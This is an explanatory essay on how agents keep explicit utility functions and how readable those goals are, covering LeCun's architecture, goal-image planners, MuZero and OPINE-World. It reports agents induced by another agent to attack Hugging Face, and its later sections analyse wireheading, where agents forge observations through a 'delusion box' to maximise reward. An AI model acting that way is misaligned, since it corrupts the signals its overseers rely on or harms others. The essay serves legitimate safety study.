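# Explicit utility functions in deep-learning agents: building them and checking what they reward

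## Agents that keep their goal in a separate part

An AI agent is a program that repeatedly takes in observations and chooses actions. Some agents predict the outcomes of various courses of action, score each outcome with a separate function, and take the course that scores best. An engineer can inspect or change such an agent's goal by going to that function, leaving the rest of the agent alone. Most deep-learning agents in use in 2026 do not work this way. Training has shaped their behaviour as a whole, and if they have goals, those goals are somewhere among the billions of numbers (the weights) that make up a neural network.

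The scoring function is an old idea. Economists and decision theorists call it a utility function and usually treat it as a description of someone's choices. In these agents it is a working component, and in the more ambitious designs it is also a neural network, which makes it harder to know which outcomes it scores highly.

### A robot, a box and a shelf

Suppose a robot arm has to put a box on a shelf. At each step it receives an observation, such as a camera image, and makes a small movement. Its *policy* is the rule or network that maps what it has observed so far to its next action.

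A *reward function* gives a number to a single step or state: 1 at the step when the box comes to rest on the shelf, 0 at all others. The *return* adds these numbers up over time, with later ones counting for less:

$$G = r_0 + \gamma r_1 + \gamma^2 r_2 + \dots$$

The discount factor γ lies between 0 and 1. In an example from Murphy's *Reinforcement Learning* (2024), γ is 0.99, so a reward of 1 contributes 0.86 to the return if it arrives after 15 steps and 0.84 if it arrives after 17. The robot therefore gets a slightly higher return by reaching the reward sooner.

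A *value function* estimates the return to expect from a state if the agent follows a given policy. If the box is already over the shelf, the value is close to 1. If the box is wedged behind a table, the value is much lower, and lower still if the policy is poor. The reward function also attaches numbers to states, but it defines what counts as success, whereas the value function is a forecast that depends on the goal, the policy and the physics of the room.

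A *utility function* scores a whole outcome or history. The return is one such score, but others don't divide as neatly into steps. For example, a warehouse manager might care whether the robot shelved twenty boxes in the order they arrived, which you can't tell from a single camera image.

Two more parts complete the machine. A *world model* predicts what will follow from a sequence of actions. A *planner* proposes sequences, runs them through the world model and keeps those with the best scores. Together they carry out the rule "choose the action sequence with the highest expected utility":

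$$a^*_{1:H} = \arg\max_{a_{1:H}} \; \mathbb{E}_{\tau \sim M(\cdot \mid s,\, a_{1:H})}\big[u(\tau)\big]$$

Here *s* is the current situation, $a_{1:H}$ is a sequence of *H* actions, *M* is the world model, which assigns a probability to each possible future τ, and *u* is the utility function. A robot that works like this usually carries out only the first action of the best sequence, then observes the new situation and plans again.

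An example with invented numbers shows what each part does. Suppose the robot can throw the box or carry it. The world model predicts that a throw takes one second and lands the box on the shelf 60% of the time, and on the floor otherwise. Carrying takes ten seconds and succeeds 95% of the time; in the other 5% the box stays in the gripper. The utility function gives 1 for a box on the shelf and −2 for a box on the floor, and subtracts 0.05 per second. Throwing has an expected utility of 0.6 − 0.8 − 0.05 = −0.25, and carrying has 0.95 − 0.5 = 0.45, so the robot carries the box. If an engineer deletes the penalty for the floor, or forgets to include it, throwing rises to 0.55 while carrying stays at 0.45, and the robot throws the box, with the same world model and the same planning.

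A harmless goal can also cause harm when the agent's world model is wrong. Levine (2026), in *Math for AI Safety*, gives the example of a delivery drone. The same drone can carry a pizza or a bomb, depending on its goal, but even a drone with the goal of delivering a pizza will set it down in traffic if its map labels a highway as the delivery address.

The classical reason to maximise an expected score, which Levine also sets out, is a theorem of von Neumann and Morgenstern. Suppose someone's preferences between gambles meet four conditions: they can compare any two gambles, their preferences contain no cycles, tiny changes in probability don't abruptly reverse a preference, and mixing the same third gamble into both options doesn't change which one they prefer. Then there is a function *u* such that the person always prefers the gamble with the higher expected *u*, and *u* is unique apart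 from its zero point and its unit. But the theorem is about choices, and an agent can choose *as if* it maximised some function without having that function anywhere inside it. Most of the difficulty in this subject comes from the difference between choosing as if maximising a function and actually containing one.

### Three places for a goal

The robot above makes each decision by consulting a goal function that people wrote. Language models can work this way too when success can be tested mechanically. For example, the goal of a system that writes programs can be a set of tests that anyone can read. The system produces several candidate programs, runs each against the tests, and continues from those that pass.

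For many tasks, nobody can write the utility function by hand. An engineer can instead train a *reward model*, a neural network that outputs rewards, and have the agent consult it. The training data is usually human judgments about which of two results is better. In the simplest version, best-of-N, a language model drafts N answers, the reward model scores them, and the user sees the one with the highest score. The goal is still stored in its own file, but it is now a neural network, so an engineer can't tell what it rewards just by opening the file.

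The third option is to use the reward only in training. The agent acts, a reward function or reward model scores the results, and an algorithm adjusts the agent's weights so that high-scoring actions become more likely. After training, the policy runs without the reward. Wei, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *When LLM Meets Tree Search*, complain that researchers use the word "reward" for both search and training. In search, the reward is an external signal that guides one decision without changing the model, whereas in reinforcement learning it permanently changes the model's weights.

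The mathematics of the two jobs can be the same, which makes the difference easy to miss. Let $\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)$ be the probability that a language model gives answer *y* to prompt *x* before anyone has applied a reward *R*. A common target for the improved system is

$$\pi^*(y \mid x) \propto \pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)\, \exp\!\big(R(x,y)/\beta\big),$$

in which good answers gain probability and β controls how strongly. As Murphy explains, one can approach this target at the moment of answering, by drawing many samples and using *R* to choose among them, or one can pay the cost in advance and fine-tune the network until it produces such answers directly. The behaviour may come out nearly the same. But in the first system an engineer who edits *R* changes the very next answer, and in the second *R* could be deleted and nothing would happen.

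Murphy also points out that the second route, fine-tuning, has a practical drawback because the resulting policy respects constraints only on average. He gives this as the reason robotics, where hard limits are common, relies so much on planning at decision time. A planner can reject every plan that moves the arm through the spot where a person is standing, while a trained policy is only unlikely to go there.

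The formula suggests a way to recover the reward after training. If fine-tuning reached its target exactly, comparing the tuned network with the original would give the reward of each answer, up to a constant for each prompt. Real training does not reach the target exactly. Even if it did, the calculation would use both whole networks, one answer at a time, and would not identify any component of the policy as the goal.

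There is also reason to doubt that the policy holds a copy of the reward function at all. In *Reward is not the optimization target*, Turner (2022) argues that in common training methods that adjust a policy directly, reward strengthens whatever computations led to it. If a robot earns reward for putting trash in a can, training strengthens its ability to spot trash and its tendency to go and pick it up, but doesn't require the robot to represent the reward. Turner adds that selecting for reward selects equally for anything that always accompanies it. If the goal in training is the only red object in the room, a policy that heads for red things does as well as one that heads for the goal.

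Turner's larger claim, that such agents will probably not come to care mainly about reward, is a conjecture, and he grants that reward *can* become an agent's target. The argument here needs only his weaker claim that a training signal does not automatically become a readable part of the agent, which is hard to dispute. Levine takes the same view and calls for a theory that would predict an agent's effective utility function from how its developers trained it. No such theory exists, so researchers have to look for these agents' goals inside the network or infer them from behaviour.

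Today's language-model agents mostly belong in this third group. Their developers first train a network to predict text, then train it to follow instructions and satisfy human preferences. Lately they have added stages that shape its character or reward it for correct answers in mathematics and programming. When the finished agent books a flight or repairs a program, it usually computes no reward. The user's request gives it a goal in the ordinary sense, but that request is an input to the policy and isn't used to score actions. How the agent interprets and acts on the request depends on its weights and on any other text it receives. Levine mentions a July 2026 incident in which hundreds of AI agents took up the goal of hacking Hugging Face, a site that hosts AI models, after another AI agent gave them that goal.

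In such agents, the world model is also spread across prompts, weights, databases, tools and the code that connects them, which makes it hard to inspect and update (*Agentic Cognitive Depth*, 2026).

Some language-model systems do keep the goal in a separate part. Wei and colleagues survey systems that search through partial answers, guided by a reward model or a test. In mathematics and programming, where reliable checks exist, researchers routinely report that such systems gain 10 to 40% over writing out the single most likely answer. The goal does not always stay separate, however. Some of these systems use the language model to score its own steps, which puts the scoring back into the same weights as the policy. Others use the best answers from the search as training data, which moves the goal into the policy.

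### What a separate part would be good for

If an agent's goal sits in a separate module, people can inspect, edit and test it without understanding how the agent pursues it. That would be of little use if the module were as complicated as the agent, but *Understanding Learned Reward Functions* (Michaud, Gleave and Russell, 2020) gives a reason to expect the module to be simpler. It uses Eliezer Yudkowsky's example of a visitor to an unfamiliar city whose local friend drives them to the airport. The visitor cannot predict any of the turns but can confidently predict the destination. "Get to the airport" is much simpler to describe than the route. Michaud and colleagues expect this gap to widen as agents become more capable, because the agents' methods become more intricate while the complexity of what people want stays constant or grows slowly.

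This is a plausibility argument, and it is weakened by relying on how short a goal is in English. "Get to the airport" is short because the listener already knows what an airport is. A function that works on camera images has to recognise one, and much of its complexity will go into that. Michaud and colleagues study learned reward functions because they think human objectives are too complicated to write by hand. Even in a tiny grid world, some of the learned functions in their experiments computed something other than the intended rule. The argument therefore supports only a comparative claim, that the objective is *easier* to understand than the policy. That seems likely for a very capable agent, but less obviously true for a simple one.

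A second advantage is that each part can be tested separately, which makes failures easier to diagnose. Michaud and colleagues observe that when an agent trained on a learned reward function fails, it is often unclear whether the reward function was wrong or the training failed to produce a good policy for it. *Agentic World Modeling* (2026) makes a similar point about planning agents. If the world model, which describes the environment, and the planner, which chooses actions, are not kept distinct, it is unclear whether a failure came from wrong predictions, a wrong objective or a poor search.

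A utility module also gives researchers a place to edit an agent's goal directly. Wentworth (2022), in *How To Go From Interpretability To Alignment*, hopes to find such a place in networks that were not explicitly built with one. He imagines researchers finding a general search process inside a trained network and setting its target. Because they would set the goal themselves, they would no longer have to ask whether training gave the agent the goal they meant. They would still have to pick the right goal, and Wentworth does not think his proposal is robust enough to try on a superintelligence.

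### Whether the module decides anything

All of this assumes that the function in the slot governs what the agent does, but it may not. In the comments on Wentworth's proposal, one critic pointed out that no agent can consider every plan. If it considers ten and picks the best, most of its behaviour comes from whatever proposed those ten. A box robot whose planner has only learned to suggest ways of carrying will carry the box under either of the utility functions above. The critic added that the shortcuts that make a search fast tend to be specific to one goal, so changing the goal means changing the shortcuts too. Wentworth replied that many shortcuts depend on the environment and not on the goal. For example, straight-line distance is a useful guide through a maze wherever the exit is.

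Another commenter gave the example of Stockfish, a chess program that combines search with many shortcuts that are useful only for winning. If its goal were instead to maximise the largest number of pawns it ever holds, its tables of solved endgames would be worthless. Learned agents surely have some shortcuts that serve only one goal and others that serve many, but the mix in a large agent has to be determined empirically.

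A version of the same problem appears in the standard planning formula itself. Looking far ahead is expensive, so planners commonly look *d* steps ahead and use a learned value function for everything beyond. In the version that Murphy gives, the planner maximises, in simplified notation,

$$\mathbb{E}\big[r_0 + r_1 + \dots + r_d + \hat V(s_{\text{end}})\big],$$

where $r_k$ is the reward that the function *R* gives *k* steps from now and $s_{\text{end}}$ is the state in which the look-ahead stops.

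The estimate $\hat V$ comes from experience with a particular reward function. If we replace *R* but keep the same $\hat V$, the agent follows the new goal for the next *d* steps and the old one after that.

Errors in the world model can also keep an agent from achieving what its utility function rewards. In *A Plan or an Adversarial Example?*, Tian, Wen and Li (2026) let a planner search for longer on a navigation task without changing its objective. Its predicted cost (utility with the sign reversed) kept falling, but its actual success rate dropped from 0.56 to 0.39.

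The first question is whether anyone can build a capable agent whose behaviour follows from its separate utility function. Even if someone does, that function may itself be a large network learned from human judgments. The second question is whether anyone can check what such a network rewards before a planner starts searching for whatever scores highest.

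## Architectures that plan with an explicit objective

In February 2022 Yann LeCun, then Meta's chief AI scientist, proposed a complete agent organised around a separate objective. Meta AI's *Yann LeCun on a vision to make AI systems learn and reason* (2022) describes six modules. A perception module estimates the current state of the world from sensor signals. A world model fills in what perception misses and predicts what will happen next, with or without a given sequence of actions. An actor proposes those sequences, a short-term memory tracks states and their costs, and a configurator adjusts the other modules to the task. The sixth module, the cost, represents the goal as a single number measuring the agent's "discomfort", and the actor looks for actions that keep this number low over the long run.

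The cost module has two parts, the intrinsic cost and the critic. Engineers write the intrinsic cost by hand, and training never changes it. It covers things like damage to the robot, wasted energy and violations of fixed rules of behaviour. The critic is a network that learns to predict future intrinsic cost. In reinforcement-learning terms, the intrinsic cost is a reward function with the sign reversed, and the critic is a value function.

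Every module is differentiable, so the actor can gradually improve its plan by calculating how a small change to each planned action would change the cost. For long tasks, LeCun proposes planning at several levels. A high-level plan for making crêpes might be "mix the batter, then fry it". A lower-level planner treats each step as a subgoal and searches for hand movements that achieve it.

### LeCun's claim about control

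According to VentureBeat's *Three ways AI is learning to understand the physical world*, LeCun told Newsweek that people can control world models of his type by setting their goals, because "by construction, the only thing they can do is accomplish those goals".

This argument has some merit, but the guarantee covers only the goal as written. The box robot without a penalty for the floor was also following its utility function exactly. If human objectives are too complicated to write by hand, as Michaud and colleagues think, a hand-written cost function will leave out much of what people want. The guarantee also depends on an accurate world model, which the pizza drone lacked.

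In the 2022 design, learned parts also influence the goal more than the word "hard-wired" suggests. The intrinsic cost is a fixed formula, but its input comes from a trained perception module. If further training changes how that module represents a damaged gripper, the formula may stop registering the damage. The critic estimates the cost beyond the planning horizon, so an error there can give a harmful plan a low total cost. The configurator may adjust the cost module's parameters for each task, so whatever trains the configurator partly sets the goal. A person could not read the critic or the configurator as they could the hand-written formula, and Meta AI lists the training of both among the open problems.

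LeCun has since left Meta to build world models at his own company, AMI Labs. According to *A toddler beats ChatGPT* (Dina, 2026), he explained the move at the RAISE conference in July 2026 and called large language models a dead end. AMI has partnered with the healthcare company Nabla in what VentureBeat describes as an effort to simulate the complexity of hospital operations and reduce the mental load on staff. The best evidence on the planning machinery comes from published research systems, some of which LeCun co-authored. These systems keep the perception module, the world model and the search, but have no intrinsic cost, critic or configurator. A person supplies the goal as a picture.

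### Planning towards a picture

*DINO-WM* (2024) and *V-JEPA 2* (2025) describe two of these planners. The version of V-JEPA 2 that controls robots is called V-JEPA 2-AC. *LeWorldModel* (Maes, Le Lidec and colleagues, 2026) describes a third, LeWM, which is much smaller and trains from scratch on a single graphics processor in a few hours. All three have an encoder, which turns a camera image into a latent state *z*, and a predictor, which computes the next latent state from the current one and an action. They learn from recordings of actions and the images that followed, without rewards.

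To set a goal, a person supplies an image of the desired result. The encoder turns it into a latent state $z_g$, and the cost of a plan is its predicted distance from there:

$$C = \lVert \hat z_H - z_g \rVert^2,$$

where $\hat z_H$ is the latent state that the predictor expects after the last of *H* actions. (V-JEPA 2-AC uses absolute differences in place of squares.) Changing the goal means changing the picture. In *DINO-WM*, the same world model starts from the same scene and makes different plans for different goal images, with no retraining.

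The planner then needs a cheap sequence of actions, and the usual way to find one is the *cross-entropy method*. Agrawal, Kalra and colleagues (2025), in *Closing the Train-Test Gap in World Models for Gradient-Based Planning*, write it out as an algorithm that runs roughly as follows:

1. Encode the current image and the goal image.
2. Start with a bell-shaped (Gaussian) probability distribution over sequences of *H* actions.
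3. Draw *N* sequences from it.
4. Run each sequence through the predictor and compute its cost *C*.
5. Keep the *K* cheapest sequences, and reset the mean and spread of the distribution to match them.
6. Repeat steps 3 to 5 a fixed number of times, then take the mean as the plan.
7. Carry out the first action, take a new image and start again.

Agrawal and colleagues used 300 sequences per round, kept the best 30, and ran 30 rounds with plans of five actions. The agent therefore evaluates 9,000 sequences, which takes 45,000 predictions, before it moves once. One weakness of the method is that averaging a plan that passes an obstacle on the left with one that passes it on the right gives a plan that hits the obstacle, although repeated refitting usually settles on one side.

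LeCun proposed planning with gradients, which takes far fewer predictions than sampling. With the DINO-WM world model, however, gradient planning reached the goal in 76% of trials on a block-pushing task and 42% on an arm-reaching task, compared with 92% and 66% for the cross-entropy method, a sampling method. The gradient planner was finding plans that scored well only because the world model's predictions were wrong. Agrawal and colleagues closed the gap by also training the world model on slightly corrupted inputs.

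On a real robot arm, V-JEPA 2-AC picked up a cup and put it down in the right place in 80% of trials, and did the same with a box in 65%. When the task was only to grasp the box, which needs precise control of the gripper, it succeeded in 25% of trials. The trials took place in laboratories that did not appear in the training recordings. People did part of the planning for the pick-and-place tasks by supplying two intermediate goal pictures as well as the final one, and the system switched between the three on a fixed schedule. The upper level of LeCun's hierarchy is meant to set such intermediate goals automatically.

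Newer systems set goals the same way. *Toward Physically Grounded JEPA World Models for Goal-Conditioned Robotic Planning* (2026) reports success rates of 98% on block pushing and 87% on a simulated task in which an arm moves a cube. The system achieves these rates by training the latent states to hold more information about the robot's actions and physical position.

A picture is easy for a person to check, but it can express only some goals. It can show where the cup should end up, but it can't rule out touching the vase on the way, because the formula above scores only the last state. It also can't express that either cup will do, that the door should stay locked (if a locked door looks like an unlocked one), or that the goal is as many boxes as possible. The picture also includes details that aren't part of the goal, such as shadows and the position of the arm, and these may count towards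 the distance. *V-JEPA 2* acknowledges that language may be a more natural way to give goals outside the laboratory.

The planner compares latent states rather than the images themselves, and the encoder determines which differences between images matter. When Maes and colleagues turned LeWM's predicted states back into images, the overall scene was right but finer details, such as the angle of the gripper, were not fully preserved. The planner may therefore miss a goal that depends on those details, even if the goal image shows them clearly. In the extreme case, called collapse, an encoder maps every image to nearly the same latent state. Prediction then becomes trivially accurate, and every plan appears to reach the goal. Much of the technical work on these models goes into preventing collapse.

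Still, these planners contain very few learned shortcuts. They have no value function or policy, and the search starts from random actions. The agent's behaviour follows from the goal, the encoder, the predictor and a few limits on the search, such as V-JEPA 2-AC's cap of about 13 centimetres per movement. However, these planners can only plan a short way ahead. In the block-pushing task that Agrawal and colleagues used, the goal was 25 steps away. Planning further ahead is hard because prediction errors accumulate and the number of possible plans grows exponentially with their length.

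### Learned rewards and tree search

An agent can account for consequences beyond the steps it simulates if it learns to estimate how promising a situation is. DeepMind's MuZero, published in 2020, did this for Go, chess, shogi and Atari video games without a simulator of their rules. It plans in latent states with a learned predictor, as the picture planners do, but has three more outputs, or "heads". The reward head predicts the immediate reward of a move, the value head predicts the return from a given state onwards, and the policy head predicts which moves are worth considering.

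These heads guide a tree search. Each simulation starts at the present state and walks down the tree of imagined moves, at each point choosing the move *a* with the highest value of (in simplified form)

$$Q(s,a) + c\,P(s,a)\,\frac{\sqrt{N(s)}}{1+N(s,a)}.$$

Here *Q* is the average return that earlier simulations found after this move, *P* is the policy head's probability for it, *c* is a constant, and *N* counts how often the search has passed through the state or tried the move. The second term favours moves with a high *P* that the search has rarely tried. When a simulation reaches a new state, the value head scores it, and the algorithm uses that score and the predicted rewards to update *Q* along the path. After a fixed number of simulations, the agent plays the move it tried most often. Training then adjusts the policy head towards the search's choices, the value head towards the returns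 and the reward head towards the game's actual rewards.

The game's reward function is therefore outside the agent, and the search uses a learned approximation of it. In chess and Go, the only reward comes at the end of the game, which the search seldom reaches, so it scores most moves almost entirely with the value head. All three heads are neural networks, so nobody can identify the goal by inspecting them.

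The policy head can keep the search from acting on a changed reward. Suppose an engineer edits the reward so that move B, which used to be bad, is now the best move available. The policy head, trained on the old reward, still gives B a probability of 1% and move A 99%. If *Q* is 0.5 for A and 0 for the untried B, and *c* = 1.25, the formula has the search first try B after about 1,800 simulations. MuZero ran 50 simulations per move in Atari games and 800 in board games, so it would keep playing A until it had retrained. The value head also learned from the old reward, which would make the agent even slower to switch to B.

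Another difficulty is that MuZero's latent states can leave out anything that never affected the original reward, because they are trained only to support the three heads. If the colour of the cars in a racing game made no difference to the score, the latent states might not record it, and an engineer could not then write a new reward that depends on colour. EfficientZero, a 2021 successor, reduces this problem by also training each predicted latent state to match the encoding of the frame that actually follows. This extra training was meant to speed up learning, and EfficientZero beat human scores on the median game of a standard Atari set after about two hours of play per game.

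### Goals written as programs

A language model can also write the world model and the goal as ordinary code. *OPINE-World* (Courtis, Li and Sanner, 2026) tests this approach on ARC-AGI-3, a set of small video games that come with no instructions. The agent sees coloured pixels and has to work out what the objects are, what its actions do and what counts as winning. Later levels add new rules.

 OPINE-World keeps notes in plain language alongside its program. They record guesses about objects, rules and goals that are still too uncertain to turn into code. The program contains a function that predicts the result of an action, a function that gives the reward, and a planner. In one game the player has to click cells until each has the colour that a neighbouring square calls for. A goal function for it, in simplified Python, could be:

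```
def solved(cells):
    return all(cell.colour == cell.required_colour for cell in cells)
```

The planner may use the program only after the program correctly reproduces every transition and reward the agent has seen so far. The system also blocks programs that pass this test by looking up the recorded answers. The planner then searches for actions that make the goal function true. If the outcome of an action differs from the prediction, the agent stops, and the language model uses the mismatch to revise the code.

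On its own, the language model Claude Opus 4.8 scored 1.5% on the benchmark's measure of efficiency relative to human players. Inside OPINE-World, it scored 78.4% and finished 20 of the 25 public games. GPT-5.5 rose from 0.5% to 84.3% and finished 21. OPINE-World keeps a table of which actions have uncertain effects on which objects, and the agent uses it to choose what to try next. When Courtis and colleagues removed the table, Claude Opus 4.8's score fell to 58.2%.

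This design has the most readable goal of all those covered here. A person who knows some Python can see what the agent is trying to bring about and correct it. But the goal function is the agent's current guess about what the game rewards, and passing the replay test doesn't guarantee that the function is right in situations the agent has not visited. The language model also strongly influences behaviour. It writes the planner, chooses when to pursue the goal and when to experiment, and plays the first level before reward-directed planning becomes available. The tests cover only games with discrete steps and no randomness, where a few lines of code can capture the rules exactly.

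### Whether separate parts cost capability

Developers will not adopt a readable objective if it makes their agents much worse. The most capable general-purpose agents in 2026 are language models with no utility module, and no agent built to LeCun's plan can do nearly as wide a range of tasks. The case for end-to-end training is that the real world is very hard to model, and an agent with a poor model will plan poorly. The roboticist Rodney Brooks argued in 1991 that the world is its own best model, so an agent can simply react to it.

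The main argument for separate parts is about data. One world model can serve many goals, and it can learn from recordings without task or reward labels. *V-JEPA 2* compares its planner with Octo, a policy that maps images directly to actions. Octo had trained on more than a million robot recordings and then on the planner's own dataset, while the planner used about 23,000 recordings. The planner moved the cup successfully in 80% of trials, compared with 15% for Octo.

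The difference is striking, but it comes from ten trials per task in each of two laboratories, and stronger end-to-end robot policies have appeared since Octo's release in 2024. The planner's encoder had also already been trained on over a million hours of internet video. *RoboJEPA* (2026) replaces the small robot dataset with a large mixture of demonstrations, so planners too may need a lot of robot data to improve much.

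Planning is slow, though less so than it used to be. V-JEPA 2-AC needed 16 seconds to choose each action, whereas LeWM completes a plan in under a second on its simpler tasks. Short horizons are a harder problem, because the best remedy, a learned value function or policy as in MuZero, brings back behaviour that the explicit objective does not control. OPINE-World suggests that the two approaches can be combined, with an end-to-end language model writing the separate parts. It is unclear whether stronger language models will still benefit from that structure, since Courtis and colleagues left systems with much stronger base models out of their comparison.

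A theorem bears on one part of this dispute. Richens, Abel and colleagues (2025), in *General agents contain world models*, consider an agent that takes a goal as input and acts on it. The goals are sequences of up to *n* subgoals, or choices between such sequences. Suppose that for every one of these goals, the agent's chance of success is at least 1 − δ times the best achievable chance. Then its policy alone determines an estimate $\hat P$ of the probability *P* that a given action in a given state leads to a given next state, with an error of at most

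$$|\hat P - P| \le \sqrt{\frac{2P(1-P)}{(n-1)(1-\delta)}}.$$

If an event's true probability is 0.5, an agent with δ = 0.1 and *n* = 51 gives an estimate within about 0.11 of that value. At *n* = 501, the bound falls to about 0.033.

The proof works by offering the agent choices. Suppose we want to know how often pulling a lever opens a gate. We give the agent the goal "the gate opens at most *k* times in 100 pulls, or it opens more than *k* times", set up so that its first action shows which outcome it is pursuing. A competent agent pursues the likelier one. If it switches from the second outcome to the first when *k* reaches about 70, the gate opens about 70% of the time. Richens and colleagues also tested a version of the method on agents in a random environment with 20 states. These agents failed completely at some goals, which breaks the theorem's assumption, but the method still recovered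 a fairly accurate model on average.

The theorem assumes a finite, fully observed environment with fixed transition probabilities, in which the agent can reach every state from every other. It does not cover agents that care only about the next step, and Richens and colleagues prove that such an agent's policy need not reveal anything about these probabilities. They conclude that a general agent must learn a world model, which removes one of the main attractions of end-to-end training. That seems right, but it doesn't show that modular training is more efficient or better, since an end-to-end agent may learn its world model implicitly and do just as well. The theorem also shows only that the policy contains information about the transition probabilities, not that the agent plans with it.

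The method also does not extract a goal. Planning produces a policy from a world model and a goal, and inverse reinforcement learning infers a goal from a policy and a world model. The algorithm of Richens and colleagues recovers the world model from a policy and goals that the experimenter supplies. Applying it to a capable agent would show how often levers open gates, but not which gates the agent would open if nobody had given it a goal.

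## What the utility function is computed from

An engineer who wants an agent to open a particular gate has to decide what the agent's utility function takes as input. The function could score the agent's observations, such as a camera image of the open gate, or the agent's model of the world, which may include gates that no camera is pointing at. People usually care whether the gate itself is open, but the agent receives only images of it.

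Scoring observations is simpler, because an engineer knows in advance what form they will take. Marcus Hutter's AIXI, the best-known theoretical agent, works this way, receiving its reward as a number in each observation. AIXI is a mathematical ideal that no real computer could run. It considers every environment that a computer program could simulate, gives shorter programs more weight, and picks the actions with the highest expected total reward.

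### The delusion box

In *Delusion, Survival, and Intelligent Agents* (2011), Ring and Orseau asked what agents like AIXI would do if they could edit their own observations. They put an imaginary device called the delusion box between the environment and the agent. The agent sends the box a small program with each action, and the box runs that program on the next observation before passing it on. At first the box changes nothing, but the agent can send a program that replaces every reward with 1, the highest possible.

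Let *P* be the probability that the agent gives to such a box existing, and let $\bar r$ be the average reward it would earn by acting honestly if the box does exist. Then

$$V_{\text{box}} \ge P \cdot 1, \qquad V_{\text{honest}} \le P\,\bar r + (1-P)\cdot 1.$$

The bound for the box allows nothing for the case in which there is no box. The bound for honesty generously assumes that honest work would then earn the full reward. The agent therefore switches to the box no later than when

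$$P > \frac{1}{2-\bar r}.$$

If honest work earns 0.6 on average, the threshold is 1/1.4, or about 0.71. At *P* = 0.8, for example, the box is worth at least 0.8 and honest work at most 0.48 + 0.2 = 0.68. Making honest work more rewarding only delays the switch. An average of 0.9 raises the threshold to about 0.91, but *P* can still exceed that as the agent explores an environment containing a box.

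An agent that seeks a goal it recognises from its observations is even easier to tempt. In Ring and Orseau's version, reaching the goal one step later halves its value. If satisfying the utility function would take three forged observations or ten steps without forgery, the agent prefers the box once *P* exceeds $2^{3-10}$, which is less than 1%. The agent also loses sight of its real surroundings because it has to replace what it sees, whereas the reward-maximising agent can forge the reward alone and leave the rest of the observation accurate.

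Ring and Orseau found one kind of agent that would not use the delusion box constantly. Its utility comes from ruling out hypotheses about the world, and it learns nothing from observations it has forged. They suggest that this may be the best design for a generally intelligent agent, but it is poorly suited to a specific task such as putting boxes on shelves. They present most of their results as "statements" backed by "arguments", which are looser than theorems and proofs.

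Researchers call this kind of behaviour wireheading, after experiments in the 1950s in which rats pressed a bar to stimulate the reward centres of their own brains. *Does Self-Evaluation Enable Wireheading in Language Models?* (2025) distinguishes it from cases in which the reward function works as designed, but its designers chose the wrong thing to measure. Choosing a better measure can fix those cases, but it doesn't help against the delusion box if the measure is still computed only from observations, because a perfect forgery produces the same observations as the real thing.

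### Scoring the model

Hibbard (2012), in *Model-based Utility Functions*, starts with an everyday case in which a person avoids this mistake. As he writes, his dogs are out of sight, but he is confident that they are resting in the kitchen and are reasonably happy. He cares about the dogs, and he judges how they are doing from his mental model of them, built from past observations. Watching a film changes what he sees but not his beliefs about the dogs, because he knows that films are make-believe.

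He proposes a utility function that works in two steps. The agent first finds the model *q* that best explains its history *h* of actions and observations:

$$\lambda(h) = \arg\max_q \; P(h \mid q)\,\rho(q).$$

Here $P(h \mid q)$ is the probability that the model would have produced those observations in response to those actions. The prior probability $\rho(q)$ halves with every extra bit in the model's description, so simpler models start with an advantage. The agent then averages utility over everything that might be going on inside the chosen model:

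$$u(h) = \sum_z P(z \mid h, q)\, u_q(h,z),$$

where *z* is a possible history of the model's internal states, including those the agent cannot see. Suppose a curtain hides the shelf, and the robot's model gives a 90% chance that the box is on it. If a box on the shelf is worth 1 and anything else is worth 0, the utility is 0.9.

The utility function is still computed from the agent's history, because the agent has no other information. But that history includes the agent's own actions, so an image of a box on a shelf adds no utility if the agent has just set the delusion box to produce it.

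The awkward part is that engineers have to write the utility function before the agent has learned the model. How hard this is depends on what they know about the environment, and Hibbard distinguishes three cases:

- **They know everything**, as in chess. They can program the model in advance and write the utility function in its terms.
- **They know something**, as with the physical world. It is too complex to program, but they know that it contains people, businesses and crops.
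- **They know nothing.** Then they cannot write a model-based utility function, and Hibbard points out that they would also struggle to write a sensible function of observations.

For the physical world, Hibbard suggests writing the utility function in terms of specifications, such as a person's name, address and photographs. The agent first spends a period learning its model, and then software matches each specification to a structure in that model. If nothing matches, the agent fails or continues to explore. Hibbard assumes that suitable matching software exists.

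In one of his two examples, a hidden switch is either on or off. It takes a new random setting every fourth step and keeps that setting in between. The agent sees a light that normally shows the switch's setting, but the agent can also make the light show whatever it chooses. At each step, the agent guesses the switch's next setting. Its utility is 1 for a correct guess and 0 for a wrong one.

During training, the agent can learn that the switch and the light are separate. If it overrides the light for a step or two and then stops, the light returns to its earlier setting, so something other than the light must have stored that setting. The utility function's specification, "the environment variable that is observed", then matches the switch in the learned model.

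Whether overriding the light is worthwhile depends on whether the utility function compares the agent's guess with the switch or with the light. If it compares the guess with the switch, an agent that leaves the light alone guesses correctly on three steps out of four and half the time on the remaining one, so its average utility is (3 + 0.5)/4 = 0.875. An agent that always overrides the light never sees the switch, and its average falls to 0.5. If the function compared the guess with the light instead, the agent could guess "on", force the light on, and score 1 every time.

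In this example, the agent needs to see the switch only once every four steps, just after it resets, so it could override the light on the other three steps without losing any utility. The model-based function therefore removes the reward for self-deception but doesn't always penalise it. Hibbard makes a similar point about deterministic environments, where an agent with an accurate model no longer needs to observe anything.

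He also admits that he argues from examples and hasn't proved that any broad class of agents would avoid deluding themselves. He reasons that an agent generally earns more utility when it can estimate the relevant parts of the world accurately, which requires undistorted observations. He does prove, under certain assumptions, that such an agent would not choose to rewrite its utility function. The reasoning is sound if the agent's model is accurate and, in particular, represents the delusion box as blocking its view of the world. In *Wireheading, the Delusion Box and Model-Based Utility Functions*, Hibbard (2013) accepts that his method needs an accurate model, but adds that inaccurate models cause simpler disasters than wireheading, just as someone who mistakes a pistol for a hair dryer may shoot themselves while trying to dry their hair.

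*Value Under Ignorance in Universal Artificial Intelligence* (Wyeth and Hutter, 2025) extends AIXI to a very wide class of utility functions over histories, including Hibbard's, partly because safe AI may need a modular utility function that users can specify. This raises the question of how to score a history that stops, since some of AIXI's hypotheses predict a few observations and then nothing more. One can interpret this as a chance that the agent dies.

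In the standard theory, a dead agent earns no further reward. Suppose a safe action gives a reward of 1 at every step, while a risky one gives 2 but has a 50% chance of killing the agent before the reward arrives. If the reward at step *t* has weight $2^{-t}$, always choosing the safe action is worth 1 and always choosing the risky one is worth 2/3. Under the same convention, an agent whose rewards are all negative can prefer death. A general utility function therefore needs an explicit value for each history that ends early. Wyeth and Hutter consider it just as natural to treat the missing predictions as ignorance about what comes next, which leads to a different rule for choosing actions.

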